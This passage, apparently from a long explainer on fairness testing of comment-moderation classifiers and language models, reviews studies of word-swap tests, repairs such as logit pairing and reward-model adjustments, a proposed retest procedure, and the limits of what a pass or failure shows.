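At a threshold of 0.5, the original model wrongly flagged one of these sentences and the blind model wrongly flagged four. Replacing the four listed words with a placeholder gave them equal scores, but those scores were too high. It also slightly widened the gap between "Muslim" and "Christian", from 0.42 to 0.45, because only "Muslim" was replaced. These sentences are not typical, since the blind model passed more of the harmless real comments that named a group than the original did. But they show that a retest should swap held-out words with listed words as well as with one another.

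A longer word list would let the repair cover more words. *TIDE* repeated an exercise from TensorFlow's guide on Civil Comments, pairing each comment with a copy that had the group words removed. Neither the guide's short keyword list nor the much larger TIDAL lexicon reduced flips overall, but the longer list did better. The repaired model's flip rate was 0.37 percentage points above the original's with the short list and 0.08 points above with the long one. For words about gay people, the flip rate fell by 0.30 points with the short list and 0.74 with the long one.

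### The cost in missed toxic comments

Overall accuracy hardly changed in Garg and colleagues' experiment. They measured it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. All versions of the classifier had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 on the public test set. But most comments name no group, so this figure is weak evidence about the comments that the repair affects.

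Among comments that contained a training word, the models with smaller gaps passed more harmless comments but caught fewer toxic ones. The share of toxic comments caught also varied more between groups. With λ = 5, the average difference between two groups rose from 8.2 to 11.2 percentage points. The error analysis described earlier found that some of the newly missed toxic comments were toxic only because of the group they named.

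A lower threshold might recover some of the missed comments. Garg and colleagues used 0.5 for every model, but pairing lowered the scores of group words, so the same threshold may be stricter for some models than for others. It would be fairer to set each model's threshold so that all the models flag the same share of ordinary comments.

Pairing with λ = 0.05 looks like the best compromise in this experiment, although a developer looking only for the smallest gap on the training words would have rejected it. It halved the gap for those words, did nearly as well as λ = 5 on the held-out words and slightly reduced both differences between groups.

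Later studies also found that retraining can make some results worse even when the average improves. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* retrained a Dutch language model with swapped copies made in four ways. On harmless template sentences, the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less. On toxic ones, it rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32, and for religion from 0.02 to at least 0.20. The average of the toxic and harmless gaps still fell from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16, so a tester who looked only at that average would have missed the increase on toxic sentences. The study suggests that unrealistic copies may have added noise, but it does not establish the cause.

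In their 2021 experiments, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues paired posts with copies that named a different group and, as a control, with copies in which a random word replaced the group's name. On about 11,000 posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, pairing with random words reduced the gap on template sentences from 1.16 to 0.99. Pairing non-hateful posts with copies that named other groups reduced it to 0.98, so some of the benefit of pairing may come from making the model less sensitive to any change of word. Their own method, which kept only swaps that a language model rated as plausible, reduced the gap to 0.53.

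In the same experiment, hiding the names of groups reduced the F1 score from 78.5% to 70.9%. Hate speech is by definition aimed at a group, so hiding the names removes relevant information.

### A replication at Carleton College

Four researchers at Carleton College in Minnesota repeated the work. Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues, in *Replication of “Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness”*, trained convolutional networks on the same Wikipedia comments. Since the original forum data are private, they tested on Civil Comments, as Garg and colleagues had recommended. On harmless comments they found these gaps:

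| Model | Training words | Held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.064 | 0.175 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.179 |
| Augmentation | 0.024 | 0.126 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.141 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.020 | 0.035 |

Blindness again did not help with the held-out words. Augmentation worked better than in the original study, perhaps because Zeng and colleagues added every possible copy of each comment, up to 34 for a single group word. When they added only one random copy of each comment, the gaps were 0.056 and 0.161, closer to those of the unrepaired model.

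Pairing at λ = 5 seems to have worked far better on held-out words than in the original study, cutting the gap by 80%. But the share of toxic comments caught also fell much more sharply. Zeng and colleagues explain that with a high λ, the gap was small simply because the model labelled most comments non-toxic. In their table of example sentences, this model scores all five between 0.060 and 0.065. A filter that gives nearly every text the same low score will pass a swap test with any word, but it will be useless for finding toxic comments.

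They suspect that the move from Wikipedia to news comments made the loss worse, and question whether pairing works well on every dataset. A value of λ chosen on someone else's comments may therefore not suit a website's own.

The same table gives the blind model's scores as 0.998 for "gay" and 0.008 for "straight", and all five sentences have different scores. If the program had replaced even two of the five words with the placeholder, their sentences would have had the same score, so the scores probably come from the network without that step. A website that uses blindness must replace the words whenever the filter runs, not only in training, so a retest should run on the complete system rather than the network alone.

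### Training with guarantees

The certified training that Zhang and colleagues compared with retraining on ADF's samples is a certified robustness method. Pruksachatkun, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* whether such methods also make error rates more equal between groups.

One of their methods, interval bound propagation, works as follows:

1. For each word, it takes the vectors of all permitted substitutes and the space between them.
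2. It calculates an upper limit on the loss that any point in that space could cause.
3. It trains the network to reduce (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × upper limit, with λ rising gradually from 0 to 0.8.

The permitted substitutes were words with similar meanings, so "girl" could become "girls" or "women" but not "boy". The groups' error rates still moved closer together. On about 97,000 comments from Jigsaw's second competition, Pruksachatkun and colleagues added up how far each group's false positive and true positive rates were from the overall rates. The total fell from 0.508 to 0.184, while the AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.913.

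Allowing swaps between male and female words gave a total of 0.237, worse than the total with similar words alone. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that the added pairs helped only on comments about men and women, while the total also covered transgender and non-binary people and several sexual orientations.

They acknowledge that the total can mislead, because a model that catches no toxic comments about any group has perfectly equal true positive rates. They do not report the rates, so readers cannot tell whether the network became fairer or just flagged fewer comments. A second method, SAFER, which randomly replaces words with similar ones during training, gave a more encouraging result with the language model BERT. The total fell from 0.553 to 0.286, and the AUC rose slightly, from 0.914 to 0.918.

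Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested only gender and sexual orientation, and they did not run a swap test. A developer who uses these methods for race or religion would still need to run both kinds of test. The guarantee covers only the substitutes on the list, so testing with held-out words matters here too.

### Repairing a language model

If a website uses a language model as its filter, the easiest repair is to change the prompt, but this needs the same retest as any other repair. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt did not reliably close the gap for women. Even with the definition, DeepSeek did not count a threat to murder "that woman" as hate speech, although it counted the same threat against each of the other six groups.

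A developer who can change the model's weights has more options. Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Demir and colleagues found that ordinary training of this kind made a small Qwen model's answers more helpful but also increased the differences in how it treated paired prompts.

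The reward model was part of the cause. It scored the same answer higher under a prompt naming a white person than under one naming a black person in 69% of comparisons, and higher under a male prompt than under a female one in 74%. A bonus that is the same for every answer to a prompt does no harm, because training compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave answers extra reward under the prompt they were written for, which encouraged the model being trained to tailor its answers to race and gender.

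Their most successful repair compares the answers to both prompts under the same prompt. Suppose x is a prompt about a woman and x′ is the same prompt about a man. The program takes the answers y′ to the man's prompt, swaps the gendered words in them (written τ(y′)), and scores them as if they were answers to the woman's prompt. With r for the reward, training reduces

½ (average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½ (average r(x′, y′) − average r(x′, τ(y)))².

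This method resembles logit pairing but compares the quality of whole answers, so two answers with different wording can still count as equal. Demir and colleagues applied it only to pairs where race or gender should not matter.

The repair gave the best ratings for equal treatment in written answers. But all four repairs tested only slowed the growth of bias, and none brought the model back to its starting point. A version trained on a mixture that included prompts where the group should matter kept the quality of its written answers to those prompts, but got fewer multiple-choice questions right when the correct answer required treating groups differently.

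A repair that matched the model's next-word probabilities did well on tests with fixed answers but much worse in open-ended writing. The retest therefore needs to cover the model's labels and, if it also explains its decisions to users, those explanations.

Demir and colleagues tested each model on prompts it had not seen in reinforcement learning, but the comparisons were still between black and white people and between women and men. Their results therefore don't show whether the repair would work for groups it didn't cover, or for religion or country.

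### A retest procedure

The following procedure checks for the problems that these studies found:

1. **Hold out words before the repair.** Keep all forms of a name together, so that "Muslim", "Muslims" and "Islam" are either all in the repair or all held out. A purely random split can put "gay" on one side and "homosexual" on the other, which makes the held-out word less of a test.
2. **Repeat with different splits.** With ten religions, five rounds that each hold out two would test every religion once. The developer can then use all ten in the final repair, and report the held-out results as an estimate for religions missing from the list.
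3. **Draw new seeds.** Use comments that played no part in training, in the repair or in the choice of λ, and keep toxic and harmless ones apart.
4. **Run both models on the same seeds.** Calculate the change for each seed and resample the seeds to get an interval. Choose a threshold for each model as described above.
5. **Swap words in every combination:** repaired with repaired, held-out with held-out, and repaired with held-out.
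6. **Compare error rates for each group.** Report the share of toxic comments caught and the share of harmless comments flagged, not only the differences between groups.
7. **Check the asymmetric pairs.** The text that deserves the higher score should still get it.
8. **Search the repaired model again** for new failures.

Suppose that a site repairs its filter with the words for Christians, Muslims and Jews and holds out those for Hindus and Sikhs. The retest gives these invented results:

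| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pairs that flip, repaired words | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| Harmless pairs that flip, repaired word with held-out word | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| Harmless comments about Muslims flagged | 12% | 5% |
| Toxic comments about Muslims caught | 84% | 70% |
| Toxic comments about Christians caught | 81% | 79% |
| Asymmetric pairs in the right order | 34 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

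The filter still treats Hindus and Sikhs differently from the other groups, and it now misses 30% of the toxic comments about Muslims, up from 16%. Someone who read only the first row would think the repair had almost completely succeeded. The developer could add the missing religions and try a smaller λ, then repeat the test with fresh seeds, because the old ones have influenced the repair.

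## What a pass or a failure does and does not show

A swap test shows whether replacing certain words in certain texts changes a classifier's output. People often conclude more than that from a result, but each of the conclusions below needs evidence that a swap test alone cannot provide.

### "The classifier passed, so it is fair to these groups"

The test changes only listed words, so it cannot detect a bias that depends on anything else in the text. Dialect is the best-documented case. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the research on African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect as offensive. Davidson and colleagues (2019) found a bias in the same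 direction in classifiers trained on five different collections of tweets.

Swapping a group's name leaves the dialect unchanged, so a pass does not rule out bias against a dialect. If a filter adds 0.3 to the score of anything in African American English, the Muslim and Christian versions of a tweet in that dialect both score 0.3 too high, and the pair passes.

Comparing error rates might not reveal this bias either, because the people who label the data can share it. Sap and colleagues found that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. A filter trained on labels from raters who didn't know the dialect can flag a harmless tweet and still match its label.

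Friendly insults cause similar errors. In a 2021 study that Sabadin and colleagues describe, a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults to cope with real hostility, and a list of neutral group names would not include those insults.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises work by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models described African Americans fairly positively when a text named their race, but judged speakers negatively when only their dialect implied it. The contrast was sharpest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. A test that swapped "black" and "white" would have missed the bias against dialect, which was the more serious problem.

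Haq and Saldías collected over 24,000 responses from two open models. Some prompts stated the user's identity, while others gave the same task in African American or Singaporean English. Refusals became more common when the prompt stated that the user was Black, but less common when it was written in dialect. The researchers wrote only one instruction per dialect, with a language model's help, so the result may not hold for natural speech. Still, a test of stated identity would have been a poor guide even to whether dialect made refusals more or less common.

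Names can also reveal a group. Replacing "Nigerian" with "French" leaves any Nigerian name in the text unchanged, and Asyrofi and colleagues found that changing only a name can change a sentiment label. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that rank emergency patients by urgency, describes a way to separate the effect of a name from the effect of the stated group. One swap changes the patient's gender but keeps the name "Keisha". Another changes "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", a name associated with the same gender and racial group, and leaves the patient's gender as it was. The second swap is a useful control because it measures how much a change of name within the same group affects the output.

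A tester can do the same for a comment filter by combining each religious word with each name. With invented scores, the result might be:

| | Peter | Mohammed |
|---|---|---|
| "... is a Christian teacher" | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| "... is a Muslim teacher" | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Changing the religion moves the score by 0.02, but changing the name moves it by 0.14. The filter would pass an ordinary swap test with a tolerance of 0.05. To confirm that the names' associations matter, the tester would need several names of each kind and control swaps such as "Peter" to "Paul".

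A classifier can pass a swap test and still treat groups differently, because words that aren't swapped, such as those for places of worship and topics, can also indicate a group. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) trained a simple classifier to infer people's occupations from online biographies by giving each word a weight. They then set the weights of words that directly indicate gender to zero. Swapping those words could no longer change the output, so the pairwise gap was zero for all 28 occupations. But for most occupations, the classifier still identified the occupation correctly at different rates for women and men. Some of the difference may come from words that indirectly indicate gender, and some from relevant differences between the biographies.

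### "Equal answers on pairs mean equal error rates"

Either property can hold without the other, as explained earlier. Garg and colleagues point out that this can happen when groups appear in different contexts. Suppose a site has 100 harmless comments about Christians, all on festivals, and 100 about Muslims, all on airport security. Swapping the words creates comments about Muslim festivals and about Christians at airports, which nobody on the site has written. Two filters might flag these numbers of comments:

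| | Christians, festivals (real) | Muslims, airports (real) | Muslims, festivals (swapped) | Christians, airports (swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Filter B | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Filter A makes no errors on real comments, so its false positive rates are equal, but its label changes in every test pair when the group word is swapped. Filter B's output does not depend on the group word, so its label never changes within a pair, but its false positive rate is 20% for comments about Muslims and zero for comments about Christians.

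A short calculation shows how the two measures are related. Let r(g, c) be the share of harmless comments about group g in context c that the filter flags, and let P(c | g) be the share of group g's harmless comments that appear in that context. For Muslims (M) and Christians (C), the difference in false positive rates is

Σ P(c | M) × [r(M, c) − r(C, c)] + Σ [P(c | M) − P(c | C)] × r(C, c),

where both sums run over all contexts. The first sum is the effect of changing the word, and the second is the effect of the groups' different contexts. For filter A, they are −100 and +100 percentage points, which cancel out. For filter B, they are 0 and +20. A swap test measures only the first sum, so equal answers guarantee equal false positive rates only if the second sum is zero. That is the case with templates, because every group appears in the same sentences.

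On real comments, the second sum can reflect an injustice. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that 81 of the 132 HateCheck templates that exist for only some groups test reclaimed slurs. Leaving these templates out makes the comparison between groups cleaner, but a filter that removes reclaimed slurs still silences the people who use them.

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure on Civil Comments texts about women and men. The table shows the differences for the language model BERT in percentage points, averaged over five runs. A positive number means the rate was higher for women. The group columns compare real comments about women with real comments about men, while the pairwise columns compare female and male versions of the same comments.

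| Training | Toxic caught, group | Toxic caught, pairwise | Harmless passed, group | Harmless passed, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.77 | +2.33 | +1.28 | −0.73 |
| With swapped copies | −2.62 | +0.36 | +1.52 | −0.24 |
| With reweighted comments | +2.09 | +4.92 | +0.39 | −1.05 |
| With a balanced sample and swapped copies | −1.66 | +0.14 | +0.57 | −0.11 |

With ordinary training, the two measures showed bias in opposite directions. The classifier caught a smaller share of the toxic comments about women than of those about men (the group gap), but when the same comments were compared in male and female versions, it caught more of the female ones (the pairwise gap). Adding swapped copies to the training data nearly closed the pairwise gaps but barely changed the group gaps. Reweighting the comments to balance the groups more than doubled the pairwise gap for toxic comments.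 Combining a balanced sample with swapped copies reduced all four gaps, though the group gap for toxic comments varied widely between runs.

These results cover only gender, and the groups overlap. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *Your fairness may vary* that 40% of the comments about men in their test set from the same collection also mention women. They also found that training the same model from a different random start could change its group fairness more than its accuracy. A developer who retrains a filter should therefore repeat both kinds of test, even if the training data are the same.

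A lenient pass mark can also hide differences between groups. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested a network trained on Jigsaw Comments. The network passed if its probability of a toxic label differed by no more than 10 percentage points between groups. The largest difference was 7.56 points for religion and 0.07 for race, so it passed on both. But in one of the study's examples, the probabilities were 2.6% for texts with the value "White", 3.6% for "Black" and 1.1% for others. Rates this low cannot differ by 10 points, even though the highest here is more than three times the lowest.

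A tester who knows how the data became biased can sometimes work out which group measure should match a counterfactual one. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) shows that if the bias comes from measurement error, the match is demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions for every group. If it comes from selecting cases by their label, the match is equalized odds. But testers seldom know the source of the bias. These results also concern counterfactual fairness in the full causal sense, so they do not automatically apply to swapped words.

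Parziale and colleagues favour pairwise tests for language models because the models' answers vary with context and from run to run, which makes group statistics hard to interpret. But repeated runs reduce the random variation in both kinds of test. A tester with labelled comments has good reason to use both, since pairwise tests measure the effect of changing the word, while error rates measure how often the classifier is wrong about comments people actually write.

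### Combinations of terms

A classifier can also treat each group fairly on its own but not people who belong to two of them. TestSGD, Zhang and Wang's tool, looks for such cases. To test "gay" with "taoist", for example, it takes comments that contain terms for the same attributes and replaces those terms with these two. It then compares how often the classifier labels these comments and all other comments as toxic. On Wikipedia comments, the largest differences were:

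| Terms | Toxic labels with both terms | Toxic labels for other comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay, taoist | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.5 points |
| gay, protestant | 12.9% | 7.5% | 5.4 points |
| gay, african american | 12.5% | 7.4% | 5.1 points |

These are the top three of 732 single terms and combinations, so chance has probably exaggerated them somewhat. With 1,000 comments on each side, the first difference, 6.5 points, has a margin of error of about 3.6 points by Zhang and Wang's formula. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for a difference that large, even after correcting for 732 comparisons.

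It is less clear that the combinations matter, because all three contain "gay". The tool also tested single terms, and "gay" alone did not make the top three, so its difference was at most 5.1 points. "Taoist" therefore added at least 1.4 points, but 1.4 points is well within the margin of error.

The number 732 equals the 48 single terms plus every pair of terms from two different attributes, except pairs of race and religion. The tool skips combinations of attributes that are rare in the training comments, so it seems never to have tested "black" with "Muslim". A tester concerned about Black Muslims would have to write texts for that combination.

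*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends testing combined attributes. It found that one fairness measure stayed near zero while another showed differences between subgroups. The second measure often could not be computed, so it is uncertain how widely this result applies.

### "A failure shows that the group word caused the output"

If a conventional classifier gives different scores to two texts that are the same apart from the swapped words, that edit caused the difference. Comparing groups of real comments is less conclusive, because they may differ in many other ways. A tester can also assign words to sentences at random, as a controlled trial requires. Chen and colleagues note that nobody can do this with people's gender.

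For a language model, the claim also requires repeated runs. *EQUITRIAGE* describes submitting 500 patient descriptions to Gemini 3 Flash twice at temperature zero, to measure how often the output changed without a swap.

But a failure does not show which property of the word had the effect. There are several possibilities:

- **Frequency.** A classifier has fewer examples from which to learn about a rare word, so its score for a sentence with that word may be erratic.
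- **Tokenisation.** A language model may treat "Christian" as one token but split "Zoroastrian" into several. The swap then changes the number and kind of tokens as well as the religion.
- **Connotation.** Different names for similar people can express different attitudes. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, give the example of "immigrants", "migrants" and "expats".

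The tester can separate these explanations by using several names for each group. Suppose a comment scores 0.40 with "immigrants", 0.12 with "people who moved here from abroad" and 0.10 with "locals". Most of the gap between immigrants and locals then comes from the word "immigrants", since a neutral description of the same people nearly removes it. The tester can control for frequency and tokenisation by comparing names that are about equally common and split into the same number of tokens. If the gap persists across all these comparisons, the classifier has probably learned an association with the group rather than with one name for it.

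The cause of a failure matters for fixing it, even if it makes little difference to someone whose comment disappears. Adding harmless examples to the training data might correct an erratic score for a rare word, but it is less likely to help with a common word that people mostly use in a hostile way.

Nejadgholi and colleagues tested a public toxicity classifier that its developers had already trained to perform well across groups. They moved the classifier's internal representation of random tweets slightly towards a certain kind of sentence and measured how often the toxicity score rose. When the sentences were "They are ..." followed by a very negative adjective, the score rose for 87% of tweets on average. With neutral or positive adjectives, it did not rise. But when the sentences were about gay people, Black people or Muslims, the score rose even with positive adjectives, as in "Black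 people are wonderful". When they were about disabled people, it did not rise even with very negative adjectives.

The group word outweighed the sentiment of the sentence. Swapping "Muslims" for "Black people" might reveal little of this effect, because the classifier over-reacts to both. A neutral subject such as "these people" would be a better comparison. The method requires access to the model's internal layers, so a tester cannot use it on most commercial services.

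### "The test measures discrimination"

Discrimination usually means treating people worse because of the group they belong to. Garg and colleagues cite a 2019 law review article by Kohler-Hausmann for the objection that it may make no sense to imagine changing a person's race. They also point to a similar debate in epidemiology.

The objection is about what stays fixed in the comparison. Asking how an employer would have treated a Black applicant if the applicant had been white seems to require the same applicant with a different race. But race can affect where people live, which schools they attend, how they speak and how others respond to them. Keeping all of that the same leaves out much of what race involves, while changing it results in a different applicant with a different life.

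Garg and colleagues reply that they change only words in a text, not anyone's identity. This is enough to show that the classifier reacts to the word, and it doesn't require them to settle what race is.

The reply applies to few other cases, for three reasons. First, the same problem arises when the tester decides what else to change. In "Our Muslim neighbours walk to the mosque", the tester must decide whether the mosque is part of being Muslim or a separate fact to keep fixed, and the two choices can produce different gaps. Names and dialects raise the same question, and the tester cannot answer it neutrally from the text alone.

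Words for social groups get part of their meaning from the groups' history and position in society, so a classifier should not give the same answer for some pairs, such as "black power" and "white power". A tester who decides which pairs to exclude is therefore making a judgement about society.

Third, the test concerns the people a text mentions, not the person who wrote it. A Christian who writes about a Muslim friend can have the comment removed because it contains the word "Muslim".

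A failure is good evidence that a classifier treats texts differently because of a group's name. If the texts are harmless, that is a fault in the classifier and may be part of a case that a website discriminates. Showing that the site discriminates against people would also require evidence of whose comments it removes and why. A pass is even weaker evidence that the site does not discriminate, because much discrimination depends on features that the test holds fixed.

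### "A larger gap means more harm"

The harm from a gap in scores depends on what a website does with them. Suppose one filter scores comments about Muslims 0.20 higher than the same comments about Christians, but nearly all of them stay below the site's threshold. A second filter has a gap of only 0.03, but this pushes 2% of harmless comments about Muslims over the threshold. If the second site receives 50,000 such comments a year, it wrongly hides 1,000 of them because of the word. The first site hides almost none, despite its larger gap.

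A gap can also shrink because the filter treats more people badly. After Zhang and Wang retrained their Wikipedia classifier, the gap in the share labelled toxic between comments with "gay" and "taoist" and other comments fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.4. The share fell from 13.0% to 8.4% for comments with both terms, but rose from 6.5% to 8.0% for the others. That rise accounts for about a quarter of the reduction in the gap. If the newly flagged comments were harmless, the retrained filter could silence more people in total, because comments without those two terms are far more common.

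The two types of error also harm different people. Baldini and colleagues explain that missing a toxic comment can leave its targets feeling threatened, while flagging a harmless one can amount to censorship. A difference in score does not show which error is occurring or how badly it affects the people involved.

Some of the most serious failures in moderation would not appear in an English swap test. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment that Facebook commissioned, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's report that Meta's systems failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. They argue that in both cases the people most exposed spoke the languages that the systems handled worst.

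Tests of five open systems in eleven languages showed that a system can look fairest in the language it handles worst if a study reports only false positives. A filter that recognises almost no abuse in a language also produces few false positives there, and it would probably pass a swap test for the same reason.

To link a gap to harm, a website would need to follow its comments and users beyond the score:

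| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| How many harmless comments does the site hide? | A human review of a random sample of hidden comments, with the total number hidden for each group mentioned |
| Whose comments are they? | A survey in which users can choose to state their religion or ethnicity |
| How long does the harm last? | Time until a moderator restores a comment, and the results of appeals |
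| How much abuse reaches its targets? | The number of views that missed toxic comments receive before removal |
| Do users change their behaviour? | Later posts and departures by people whose comments the site hid |

Appeals alone would undercount mistakes, because many people never appeal, and those who feel least welcome may be the least likely to. The random sample of hidden comments avoids this problem.

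The last question is the hardest, because people whose comments a site hides may differ from other users in many ways. One solution is to compare users whose harmless comments scored just above the threshold with users whose harmless comments scored just below it. With a threshold of 0.60, comments scoring 0.61 and 0.59 should be much alike, but the site hides only the first. If users whose comments were hidden post less over the next month than the others, the removal is a likely cause. The comparison covers only comments near the threshold, and a site would need many of them for each group. It would also need to check that users had not learned to reword their comments to stay just below the threshold.
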